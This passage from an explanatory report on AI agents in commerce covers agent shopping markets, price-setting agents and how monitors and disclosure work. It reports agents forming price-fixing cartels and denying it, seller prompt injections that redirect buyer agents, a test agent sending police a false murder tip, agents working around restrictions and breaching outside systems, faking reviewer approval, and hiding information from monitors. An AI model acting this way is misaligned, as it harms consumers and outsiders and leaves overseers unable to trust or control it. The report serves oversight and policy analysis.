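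The companies that write the payment standards may not settle these questions themselves. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group on payments, and that Google and Mastercard contribute technical work. All of these companies benefit if every agent can pay at every shop, so they have good reason to agree on formats and signatures. But, as Wagman observes, each party would prefer that somebody else bear the losses.

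## Markets in which agents buy and sell

A payment mandate can stop an agent from spending more than $120 on running shoes, but it does not show whether the agent passed over the same pair for $80. If many people shop through agents, and sellers use agents too, the same mistake can recur in thousands of purchases and sellers can learn to exploit it. Researchers have studied these markets mostly through simulations and small trials. Their results suggest that the risks change in five ways.

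| Change in risk | What tests have shown | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Errors multiply with volume | Agents overspend, overpay and miss cheaper offers | How much real shoppers lose |
| One model's flaw affects many buyers | A model update changed which products an agent chose | That many real buyers will lose money at the same time |
| Stronger agents gain at weaker agents' expense | Stronger models got better prices, including for real goods | That this will widen inequality |
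| Sellers adapt to agents' biases | Reworded descriptions and false claims changed agents' choices | How many real sellers will do this |
| Agents coordinate prices | Agents formed cartels in simulated markets | That such agents already raise prices in real shops |

The shopping and bargaining studies described here date from 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The simulations of vending businesses, in which some agents fixed prices, are from 2026.

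### What consumers could gain

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, published the research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* on 9 March 2026. The paper begins with the time it takes to compare tariffs, switch providers, manage subscriptions and pursue complaints. People with little time or confidence often get worse deals. An agent could watch the market continuously and move its user to a cheaper broadband or insurance contract, within limits set by the user. If more customers switched, suppliers would have more reason to compete, and new businesses might find it easier to enter the market.

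These benefits depend on agents being able to work with many suppliers. A customer who cannot move their data, or their agent's memory of their preferences, to another service may get stuck with the first agent they choose. The CMA paper also warns that an agent may steer its user towards products that earn more for somebody else. In March 2026 the paper described most consumer deployments as limited and cautious.

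*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a project led by Microsoft, offers some evidence that agents can reduce the effort of searching. It simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. One customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search for restaurants, but had to ask the restaurants' agents about prices and amenities before it ordered and paid. The larger version of the simulation had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

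The researchers scored each purchase with a simple formula:

Utility = V × F − P

V is the value of a suitable order, set at twice the average price of the items. P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A $10 plate at a restaurant with both amenities then scores $12, while a $9 plate at a restaurant without live music scores −$9 because F is 0.

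Using an ordinary keyword search, agents running on leading models did better than a hypothetical shopper who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents evidently found out things that a person might have had to phone several restaurants to learn. No human shoppers took part, so the test does not show how well people would have done.

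Agents served customers worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not choose better as a result. Easy access to the whole market is therefore not enough if the agent cannot choose well among the businesses it finds.

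Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial the company ran with real goods in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then bargained with one another on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Afterwards, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. These were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, so the wider public may be less keen.

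### Errors that multiply with volume

*The Automated but Risky Game* (June 2025) tested nine models as buyers and sellers of consumer products. Each buyer's agent had a budget, and each seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Both limits were instructions, and the agents sometimes broke them. As a buyer, GPT-4.1 exceeded its budget at a rate of 2.18%, compared with 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. No model exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. The violations occurred with lower budgets, some of which were deliberately set below the seller's cost. The buyer's agent should then have walked away, but some agents agreed to a price they couldn't afford.

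A cap enforced by a payment company would have prevented those overspends, but not some of the other losses. Several models paid more than the listed retail price when their budget allowed it. In the conversations the researchers examined, the seller's agent often asked about the budget early. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite being told not to unless strictly necessary, and the seller's agent then raised the price towards that figure. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the DeepSeek models avoided this mistake.

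Buyers' agents also bargained less hard when they had larger budgets. The average discount they obtained was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. A generous spending limit can therefore cost the buyer money even if the agent never exceeds it. The AP2 payment protocol keeps the buyer's limit out of the mandate that goes to the shop, but that offers little protection if the agent mentions the limit in conversation.

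In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (October 2025 version), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues gave agents the simpler task of choosing one of eight listings on a mock shopping page. When one listing was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one listing instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Newer models generally made fewer of these mistakes than older ones, and all of them did better when the differences were larger.

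Mistakes like these cost each buyer very little. Suppose agents make a million purchases, miss a cheaper identical item in 9% of them, and lose 50p each time. The buyers lose £45,000 in total, but nobody loses more than 50p on a purchase. Few people would bother trying to recover 50p, and most would never find out they had lost it, because they would have to look through the offers their agent had rejected. One participant in Project Deal noticed that Claude had bought him the same snowboard he already owned, but a buyer who misses a discount still receives the item they wanted and has no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

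Regulators and companies that rely on complaints will probably underestimate such losses. The agent's provider can find them more easily if it has kept records of what the agent bought and which offers the agent saw, because it can compare the two. But the provider has little financial reason to look if the buyers bear the cost.

### One model's flaw, many buyers

Even large numbers of errors are manageable if the errors are independent. Suppose agents make 10,000 purchases, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and each failure costs £50. The expected loss is £5,000, from 100 failures. If the errors have a common cause, the expected loss stays the same, but the range of likely outcomes becomes much wider.

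For *n* purchases that each fail with probability *p*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the last bracket equals 1, so the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If *ρ* is 0.1, the bracket equals 1,000.9, and the standard deviation rises to about 315.

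| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Standard deviation of failures | About 10 | About 315 |
| Standard deviation of loss | About £500 | About £15,700 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect, because the formula applies it to every pair of purchases, and 10,000 purchases contain about 50 million pairs. A flaw would produce almost exactly this correlation if it appeared in one of every eleven batches of 10,000 purchases and caused 11% of the purchases in that batch to fail. The affected batch would have about 1,100 failures, costing £55,000, and the other ten would have none.

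Suppose an agent's provider sets aside £6,000 per batch for refunds. With independent errors, this would cover nearly every batch. With the shared flaw, the provider would need none of the money for the first ten batches, then fall £49,000 short in the eleventh unless it had saved the earlier reserves. A provider that looked only at its average loss would see no difference between the two cases.

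The figure of 0.1 is an assumption used to illustrate the effect, not a measurement of real agents. But the tests by Allouah and colleagues show how agents could come to share errors. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. Everyone using that agent would have received the new preference at once, without changing anything themselves.

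Agents running on different models also tended to choose different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler never sold. If most shoppers relied on one model, its biases could determine which products stayed on the market, even if the shoppers' tastes were more varied.

Shared errors are easier to notice and correct than scattered ones. A provider that receives 1,100 complaints about the same fault is likely to notice it, and a single correction can protect every user. Using a variety of models would make such a large loss less likely, but the remaining errors would be harder to trace.

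### Stronger agents against weaker ones

In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market. Only one determined which goods changed hands. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Running the versions in parallel let the researchers compare what different agents obtained for the same belongings.

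Across items that sold at least twice, Opus agents earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, which is about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 mean price. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers think the stronger one is worth paying for, but random assignment makes the result fairly convincing.

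The participants with weaker agents mostly did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. They had seen the results of all four markets side by side, while an ordinary customer would see only one result and have even less reason to suspect a problem.

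Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not help either. Sellers who gave this instruction got higher prices, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. At least in this trial, a person with a weak agent could not make up for it with better instructions.

*The Automated but Risky Game* found a similar imbalance in simulated bargaining. It compared negotiations between two DeepSeek-R1 agents with negotiations in which a weaker model replaced one of them. Weaker sellers earned 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them, GPT-3.5, earned about 14% less. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. The average payments in this comparison exceeded $1.2 million, so very expensive items probably dominate the percentages, which may not apply to everyday shopping.

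The researchers worry that consumers may use small models that run on their own devices while merchants use large ones in the cloud. This difference would matter most where prices are negotiable, because a seller's stronger agent has less to gain from a buyer's weaker one when a shop charges everyone the same price. If agents made haggling easy enough to become common again, people who could not afford a good agent might lose the protection of fixed prices.

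### Sellers that adapt to agents

Allouah and colleagues measured which parts of a shopping page influence an agent. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product types, randomly changing positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then fitted a model that assigns each listing a weight, where the agent's chance of picking a listing is its weight divided by the total weight of the eight listings on the page.

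Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 has a 10% chance of choosing a particular mousepad. If the mousepad has a selection weight of 1, the other seven listings have a combined weight of 9. An "Overall Pick" label from the shopping site multiplies the mousepad's weight by e^1.06, or about 2.9. Its chance becomes 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 9), or about 24%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same label raises the chance from 10% to about 43%. A "Sponsored" label slightly lowers the chance with all three models tested.

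The fitted model can also be used to express the label's value in money. With Claude Sonnet 4, the seller could raise the mousepad's price from £10 to about £19.20 before the increase cancelled out the label's advantage. A shopping site that awards such labels therefore has a lot of influence over what agents buy and how much their users pay.

Position on the page also affected which products the agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it appeared in the middle of the top row as when it appeared in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column. Instructing the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which remained even when a plain list of product data replaced the page. Instructing them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price, so users have some control over agents' choices, but not enough to remove the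 position bias.

Sellers can also influence agents' choices by rewriting product descriptions. The researchers asked another AI system to improve one product's description without inventing any features. A quarter of these edits had a statistically significant effect. The average gain in market share was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. The largest was 23.6 points, for a phone case when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the buyer. A rule against false advertising would not prevent this, because the new descriptions were not supposed to contain anything untrue.

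Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest methods. Some restaurants in their marketplace claimed awards they had not won, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others put prompt injections in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two small open models, the injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest restaurant. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tricks, but some of the strongest injections worked on it, so a model that resists ordinary marketing tricks can still be vulnerable to an attack.

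Honest sellers could gain an advantage by responding quickly. Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. A better offer that arrives later has little chance of being accepted, so a restaurant might gain more from faster software than from better food. The marketplace could reduce this incentive by holding all offers briefly and releasing them together.

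### Price coordination

Anthropic's Project Vend made an agent the seller by having Claude run a small business from the company's office. Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, also put agents in charge of real vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, while people could restock the machines for a fee.

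Andon Labs uses a simulation called Vending-Bench to see how agents behave over longer periods. In its second version, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In the Arena version, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. They can raise their scores by forming a cartel to fix prices.

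| Results published in 2026 | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised price fixing; bottled water rose to $3 |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels less than earlier Claude models, and earned less |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Proposed price fixing to its rivals, which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price to its rivals, then undercut them |

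Futurism reported that in the February test, Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. The May result, from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), suggested that developers could reduce such behaviour, though perhaps with lower profits for the agent. The next model, Fable 5, reversed the improvement. In further simulations described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, though with so few runs, luck could explain part of the gap. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of its emails concerned coordination.

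One comparison suggests that a model can succeed without such tactics. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited Arena results in which GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 without using dishonest methods. Altman has an obvious interest in the comparison.

#### Why a cartel can break down or last

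The July test placed GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 on a simulated San Francisco street, where all three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 still finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

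A simplified example shows Sol's incentive to break the agreement. Suppose customers want 300 bottles a day and always buy from the cheapest machine. If all three agents charge $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes a profit of $65. If one cuts its price to $2.14 while the others stay at $2.15, it sells all 300 and makes $192. Customers save only a cent a bottle unless the other agents respond with larger cuts.

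Suppose the others drop their prices to $1.50 the next day and keep them there. Nobody makes a profit after that, and the agent that broke the agreement has earned $192, when it would have made $195 by keeping the agreement for three days. Breaking it therefore pays only if the agent expects the cartel to end soon anyway or its rivals to respond slowly. Software that watches prices constantly can respond within minutes, which leaves less to gain from a price cut and makes a cartel easier to sustain.

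#### Coordination without an agreement

The CMA's blog post *AI and collusion* (March 2026) describes several ways prices can become coordinated. Sellers may make an agreement themselves and use pricing software to carry it out, as in a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon. Competitors may also use the same pricing service, which can pass information between them, or use programs that predictably match price rises and punish cuts. AI systems told only to maximise profit may learn to coordinate by themselves.

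The vending agents fall between these cases. Their goal was to make money, and they negotiated agreements by email. *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* gives similar examples from simulated auctions, where seller agents proposed minimum prices to one another and one insisted on taking turns. An investigator who had such messages would have good evidence of coordination.

Coordination without messages is harder to prove. The CMA cites simulations by Fish and colleagues in which language-model pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the agents' instructions affected the result. The CMA also cites real-market evidence from German petrol stations and online sellers, but does not present it as a test of language-model agents. Keppo and colleagues found that having more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk. The CMA concludes that researchers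 have not reached a consensus.

The vending results may exaggerate the risk in real shops. The score counts only money, and a simulated agent has no customers who complain to a regulator. A real business could also forbid its agent to contact competitors. But many businesses will judge a pricing agent mainly by its profits, and may not ask how it earned them.

### Why limits on each agent do not limit the market

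Suppose the owners of three competing vending machines each let their agent charge anything from $1.50 to $3 a bottle, and all three agents charge $2.15. A program that checks each price against the allowed range before it takes effect would approve it. But whether the price is fair or the result of price fixing depends on how all three agents arrived at it, and a program that checks only one agent's actions cannot determine that.

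A ban on discussing prices with competitors would have stopped the emails in Andon Labs' simulation, but it would not prevent agents from learning to match one another's public prices. Checking messages may also fail, because agents can hide information in innocent-looking text. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a message about the weather.

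Comparing prices and costs across all three machines could reveal more, but the owners should not pool their confidential data to do this, because sharing it could help them coordinate. A marketplace operator or regulator is better placed to make the comparison. The CMA says it is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion. Similar prices alone would not prove collusion, because competing sellers with the same costs often charge about the same.

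Limits on individual buyers' agents can also miss harm that adds up across many purchases. Suppose an update makes a popular shopping agent overrate a £45 kettle, and 10,000 buyers who have each set a £50 cap end up with one. Every purchase is within its cap, but together the buyers have spent £450,000 on a poor kettle, and better kettles have lost sales. The agent's provider could catch this by giving the update to a small group of users first and comparing their purchases with everyone else's, whereas each shop or buyer could see only their own transactions.

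*Agentic AI and consumers* describes an imaginary service that manages a customer's shopping and household bills. The CMA's suggested safeguards include disclosing the agent's limitations and commercial ties, getting the customer's confirmation before high-risk actions, keeping audit logs and making clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. These would help a customer whose own agent made a mistake or favoured a seller. They would do much less for someone buying water from the three vending machines, because that customer would still pay the cartel's price even if their agent compared every price, chose the cheapest bottle and kept a perfect record.

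## The false police tip: detecting and reporting what an agent did

A complete record of an agent's actions is no use until someone reads it. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real murder. The evidence was in Anthropic's test logs, but no one at the company found it for ten weeks.

### A form on a police website

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case, along with other actions Claude models took on real websites. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making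 purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open cases. At 11:27 pm on 18 July the model filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

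| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip, and the notification email goes to the police's spam folder |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip, ends the automated test and adds a validation step for future tests |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 8 October | The company and the police meet, and officers find the tip in their records |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police issue a statement |

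Anthropic's report says it told the police on 8 October, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) and most other accounts give 7 October. If 7 October is correct, the police went 81 days without knowing about the tip, and Anthropic knew about it for the last nine, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) points out. Anthropic said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. That is a weak reason for the delay, because the police needed only the text of the tip and the time it arrived, and Anthropic already knew enough on 28 September to shut the test down.

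The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The tip never reached the unit that vets such information, and the police found no breach of their systems. They said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that the incident was no less serious, since an AI system had posed as someone with knowledge of a homicide.

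According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. This describes the police tip poorly, because no restriction blocked the model. Anthropic's more specific explanation is that Claude seems to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but a detective reading the form could not have known that.

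The report also covers cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a web tool. In another test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but it submitted several because it expected one more confirmation page. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests also sent 20 visa applications through a US State Department website, one in May and 19 in August. None had been processed when Anthropic discovered them. If the company had found the police tip in July, it might have stopped its agents from submitting forms before the 19 August applications.

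Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. Novaknown observes that in Philadelphia this was because of a spam filter and the police's own review rules.

Anthropic was the developer, deployer and principal, so responsibility was clear once the facts came out. Until then, the police had only an anonymous message that appeared to come from a member of the public. The limits on the model were instructions, and a program can't check a term as vague as "destructive". A rule against submitting forms on outside websites would have been easy to enforce and would have stopped the tip.

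Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It has moved some tests offline and is changing how it trains its models. It also built software that, in testing, blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but a check designed around known incidents may not catch new ones.

### The breach at Hugging Face

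In the same month, agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose staff contained the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI security tool had already flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. OpenAI's on-call staff traced it to the agents and decided that the test did not need to stop.

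Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, because its monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. The agents had also reached an account belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and another at a service OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check what the agents had done, and arranged for two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later opened an inquiry. Its chairman has warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. The FTC can compel a company to hand over internal documents, which a customer of Modal Labs would normally have to sue to get.

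### Four ways to catch a breach

Monitoring means having people or software watch an agent's actions to detect breaches during or after the act. A deployer has four chances to find out that something has gone wrong: approval beforehand, monitoring during the act, monitoring after it, and complaints afterwards.

*Approval before an act* means that a person must approve an action before the agent takes it. Anyone who had read the police tip before it went out would almost certainly have stopped it. But people tend to stop reading when there is a lot to approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many had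 apparently switched from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something went wrong. That can work for code, which a user can usually restore, but it is too late to interrupt an agent once it has submitted a police form.

Approval also needs a record that the agent cannot write. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found cases where agents falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their work.

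*Live automated review* replaces the person with software fast enough to check every action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks it from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a fixed rule such as a £50 refund limit, a classifier estimates which category an action belongs to, so it can block harmless actions or miss harmful ones.

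*Later review* lets a company prevent repeat breaches and tell the people affected, though it comes too late to prevent the first breach. The company can read a random sample of its agents' actions or search all of them. Suppose the agents take a million actions, 1,000 of which break a rule, and staff read a random 1%. They can expect to see about ten of the breaches, which is enough for a rough estimate of how common breaches are but leaves about 990 undiscovered. A single false tip would have a 1% chance of being in the sample.

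Searching every relevant transcript is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, but it missed another set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Gathering material for METR, an outside organisation, led Anthropic to notice the omission in August.

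Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity tests first and the tests it considered lower-risk, including the one on random websites, last. That order was reasonable, but it partly explains why the police tip went undiscovered for so long.

*Complaints* depend on the people affected noticing something. Hugging Face's security staff noticed an attack. But the Philadelphia police had no reason to look in a spam folder for a message from an AI model, and a member of the public named in such a message would have been even less likely to find it.

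### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company puts a live monitor on those million actions, and the monitor catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags only 1% of proper actions. It catches 950 of the 1,000 breaches, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 proper actions. Only about 9% of its 10,940 flags are therefore real breaches.

This is called the base-rate problem, because the result depends on how common breaches are to begin with. The same monitor looks much better or worse if that rate changes:

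| Breaches per million actions | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | About 9% |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 9,800 | About 66% |

The bottom row uses a rate of 2%, close to what Zhang found for each of two kinds of severe misbehaviour, evading monitoring and misrepresenting success. Zhang counted sessions, which each contain many actions, so the rate per action would be lower. Breaches that affect strangers are probably rarer still, which puts them near the top of the table, where nearly every alarm is false.

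If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, 10,940 flags take about 365 hours, or nine working weeks. Staff who find nothing wrong in ten out of eleven flags will be tempted to dismiss the next one quickly. Whether or not this happened at OpenAI on 27 June, it is a good reason not to rely on alerts alone. If the monitor blocks everything it flags, nobody has to read the flags immediately, but it also stops agents from taking 9,990 proper actions for their users.

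A second monitor can reduce the false alarms. Suppose it has the same error rates and checks only what the first one flagged. It would keep about 903 of the 950 real breaches and about 100 of the 9,990 false alarms, so 90% of the remaining flags would be real. Missed breaches would rise from 50 to about 97. The calculation assumes the two monitors make independent errors, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

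Anthropic's later search had two stages of this kind. The first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first stage searched for internet access, not misconduct, so finding only one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts does not mean that it worked badly. But no company could employ enough people to read 9.2 million transcripts, so the result depends on how well Claude judges the behaviour of other Claude models.

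### What safety tests can predict

A deployer might start with published safety tests to estimate how many breaches to expect, but the results depend on the situations the testers chose, and an agent may seldom meet similar ones in ordinary use. A test also covers only the kind of misconduct it was designed to find. Claude Haiku 4.5 did roughly what it was asked to do in its test when it sent the false tip, so a test for cheating might not have counted this as misconduct.

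Agents may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that models do badly partly because they misjudge what a test is measuring.

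This is more reassuring than the usual worry that models behave well only when tested. But it gives no formula for converting test results into a rate for real use, so deployers still have to measure their own agents' behaviour, preferably by having people read a random sample as well as counting flags.

### What a reporting duty would specify

Anthropic and OpenAI chose when to disclose these incidents and how much to disclose. A law that required reporting would have to specify at least the threshold for reporting, the deadline, who receives the report, and what the affected third party is told.

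A reporting *threshold* based on serious harm would probably have excluded the police tip, because a spam filter caught it. The duty could instead depend on the act, applying, for instance, whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without permission or sends false information to a public authority. That would cover both the police tip and the Hugging Face case. Some such restriction to outsiders is necessary, because if every severe case of the kind Zhang counted were reportable, a company with a million coding sessions a day might have to file tens of thousands of reports daily, mostly about its customers' own code.

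The length of a reporting deadline matters less than when it starts. EU and UK data protection law usually gives an organisation 72 hours after it discovers a personal data breach to tell the regulator. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have reported the tip by 1 October, six days earlier than it did. But 72 of the 81 days had passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that period, and it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents.

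A better duty would also set a time limit for reviewing the logs of agents that can act on outside systems. Under a 14-day limit, Anthropic would have had to check the July test by 1 August and tell the police by 4 August, perhaps in time to prevent some of that month's visa applications. The review would have to be mostly automatic, which would introduce errors.

The *recipient* could be a regulator, a security agency or both. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, but no single body was responsible for comparing Anthropic's incidents with those at other companies. Such a body might have noticed that tests by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reached outsiders' systems between January and July 2026. If a regulator had learned of the first case promptly, it could have told the other companies to check whether their test environments were really closed.

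*Notice to the third party* should be sent without waiting for the regulator or for a finished investigation. It should state what the agent did and when, include a copy of anything it sent, and name someone to contact. The Philadelphia police found the tip in their records within a day or so of hearing about it. A public report can come later and contain less. Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

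The duty would also have to define who counts as affected. The police received the false tip, but if they had believed it, the victim's family and anyone the detectives came to suspect would have had at least as much interest in learning that it was invented.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

Voluntary disclosure has produced detailed reports, and companies deserve some credit for publishing their own failures. But outsiders cannot tell a company that had no incidents from one that did not disclose them. Bot Mutiny cites a report in The Verge that Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Conrad Stosz of the AI research organisation Transluce, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,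 welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

Mandatory reporting would also help people who cannot complain because they do not know that anything happened. In the Philadelphia case, for example, the police would probably never have discovered the tip's origin on their own.

One objection to a reporting duty is that it could punish the companies that monitor their agents most carefully. They would find more incidents, file more reports and look worse than competitors with poor monitoring. Protecting companies from penalties when they report promptly would reduce this problem, as would requiring every company to run the same minimum checks. Neither would remove it, because outsiders can't easily measure how well a company monitors its agents.

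Reports can also be too numerous or too early. If the company with 10,940 flags had to report each one, the regulator would receive about ten false alarms for every real breach. Requiring companies to report only confirmed incidents avoids this, but a company could then put off confirming them. Early reports may also get the cause wrong. That is a reason to let companies correct a report later, but a much weaker reason to delay telling someone that their records contain false information.

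The burden would be heaviest for small deployers. A company the size of PocketOS has nobody to review logs every fortnight, and it may not understand what its agent did until a supplier explains it. The duty could fall first on large developers and on platforms that run agents for others, because they hold most of the logs and can automate the review. A small deployer would then only have to report what it knew about and tell the people affected.

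A narrow duty like this seems justified for confirmed acts against outsiders, where a short notice is a small burden and the affected person has no other way to learn what happened. It would do little about operators who stay hidden, as MJ Rathbun's operator did at first.

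## Who answers in law: from Air Canada's chatbot to the rules of 2026

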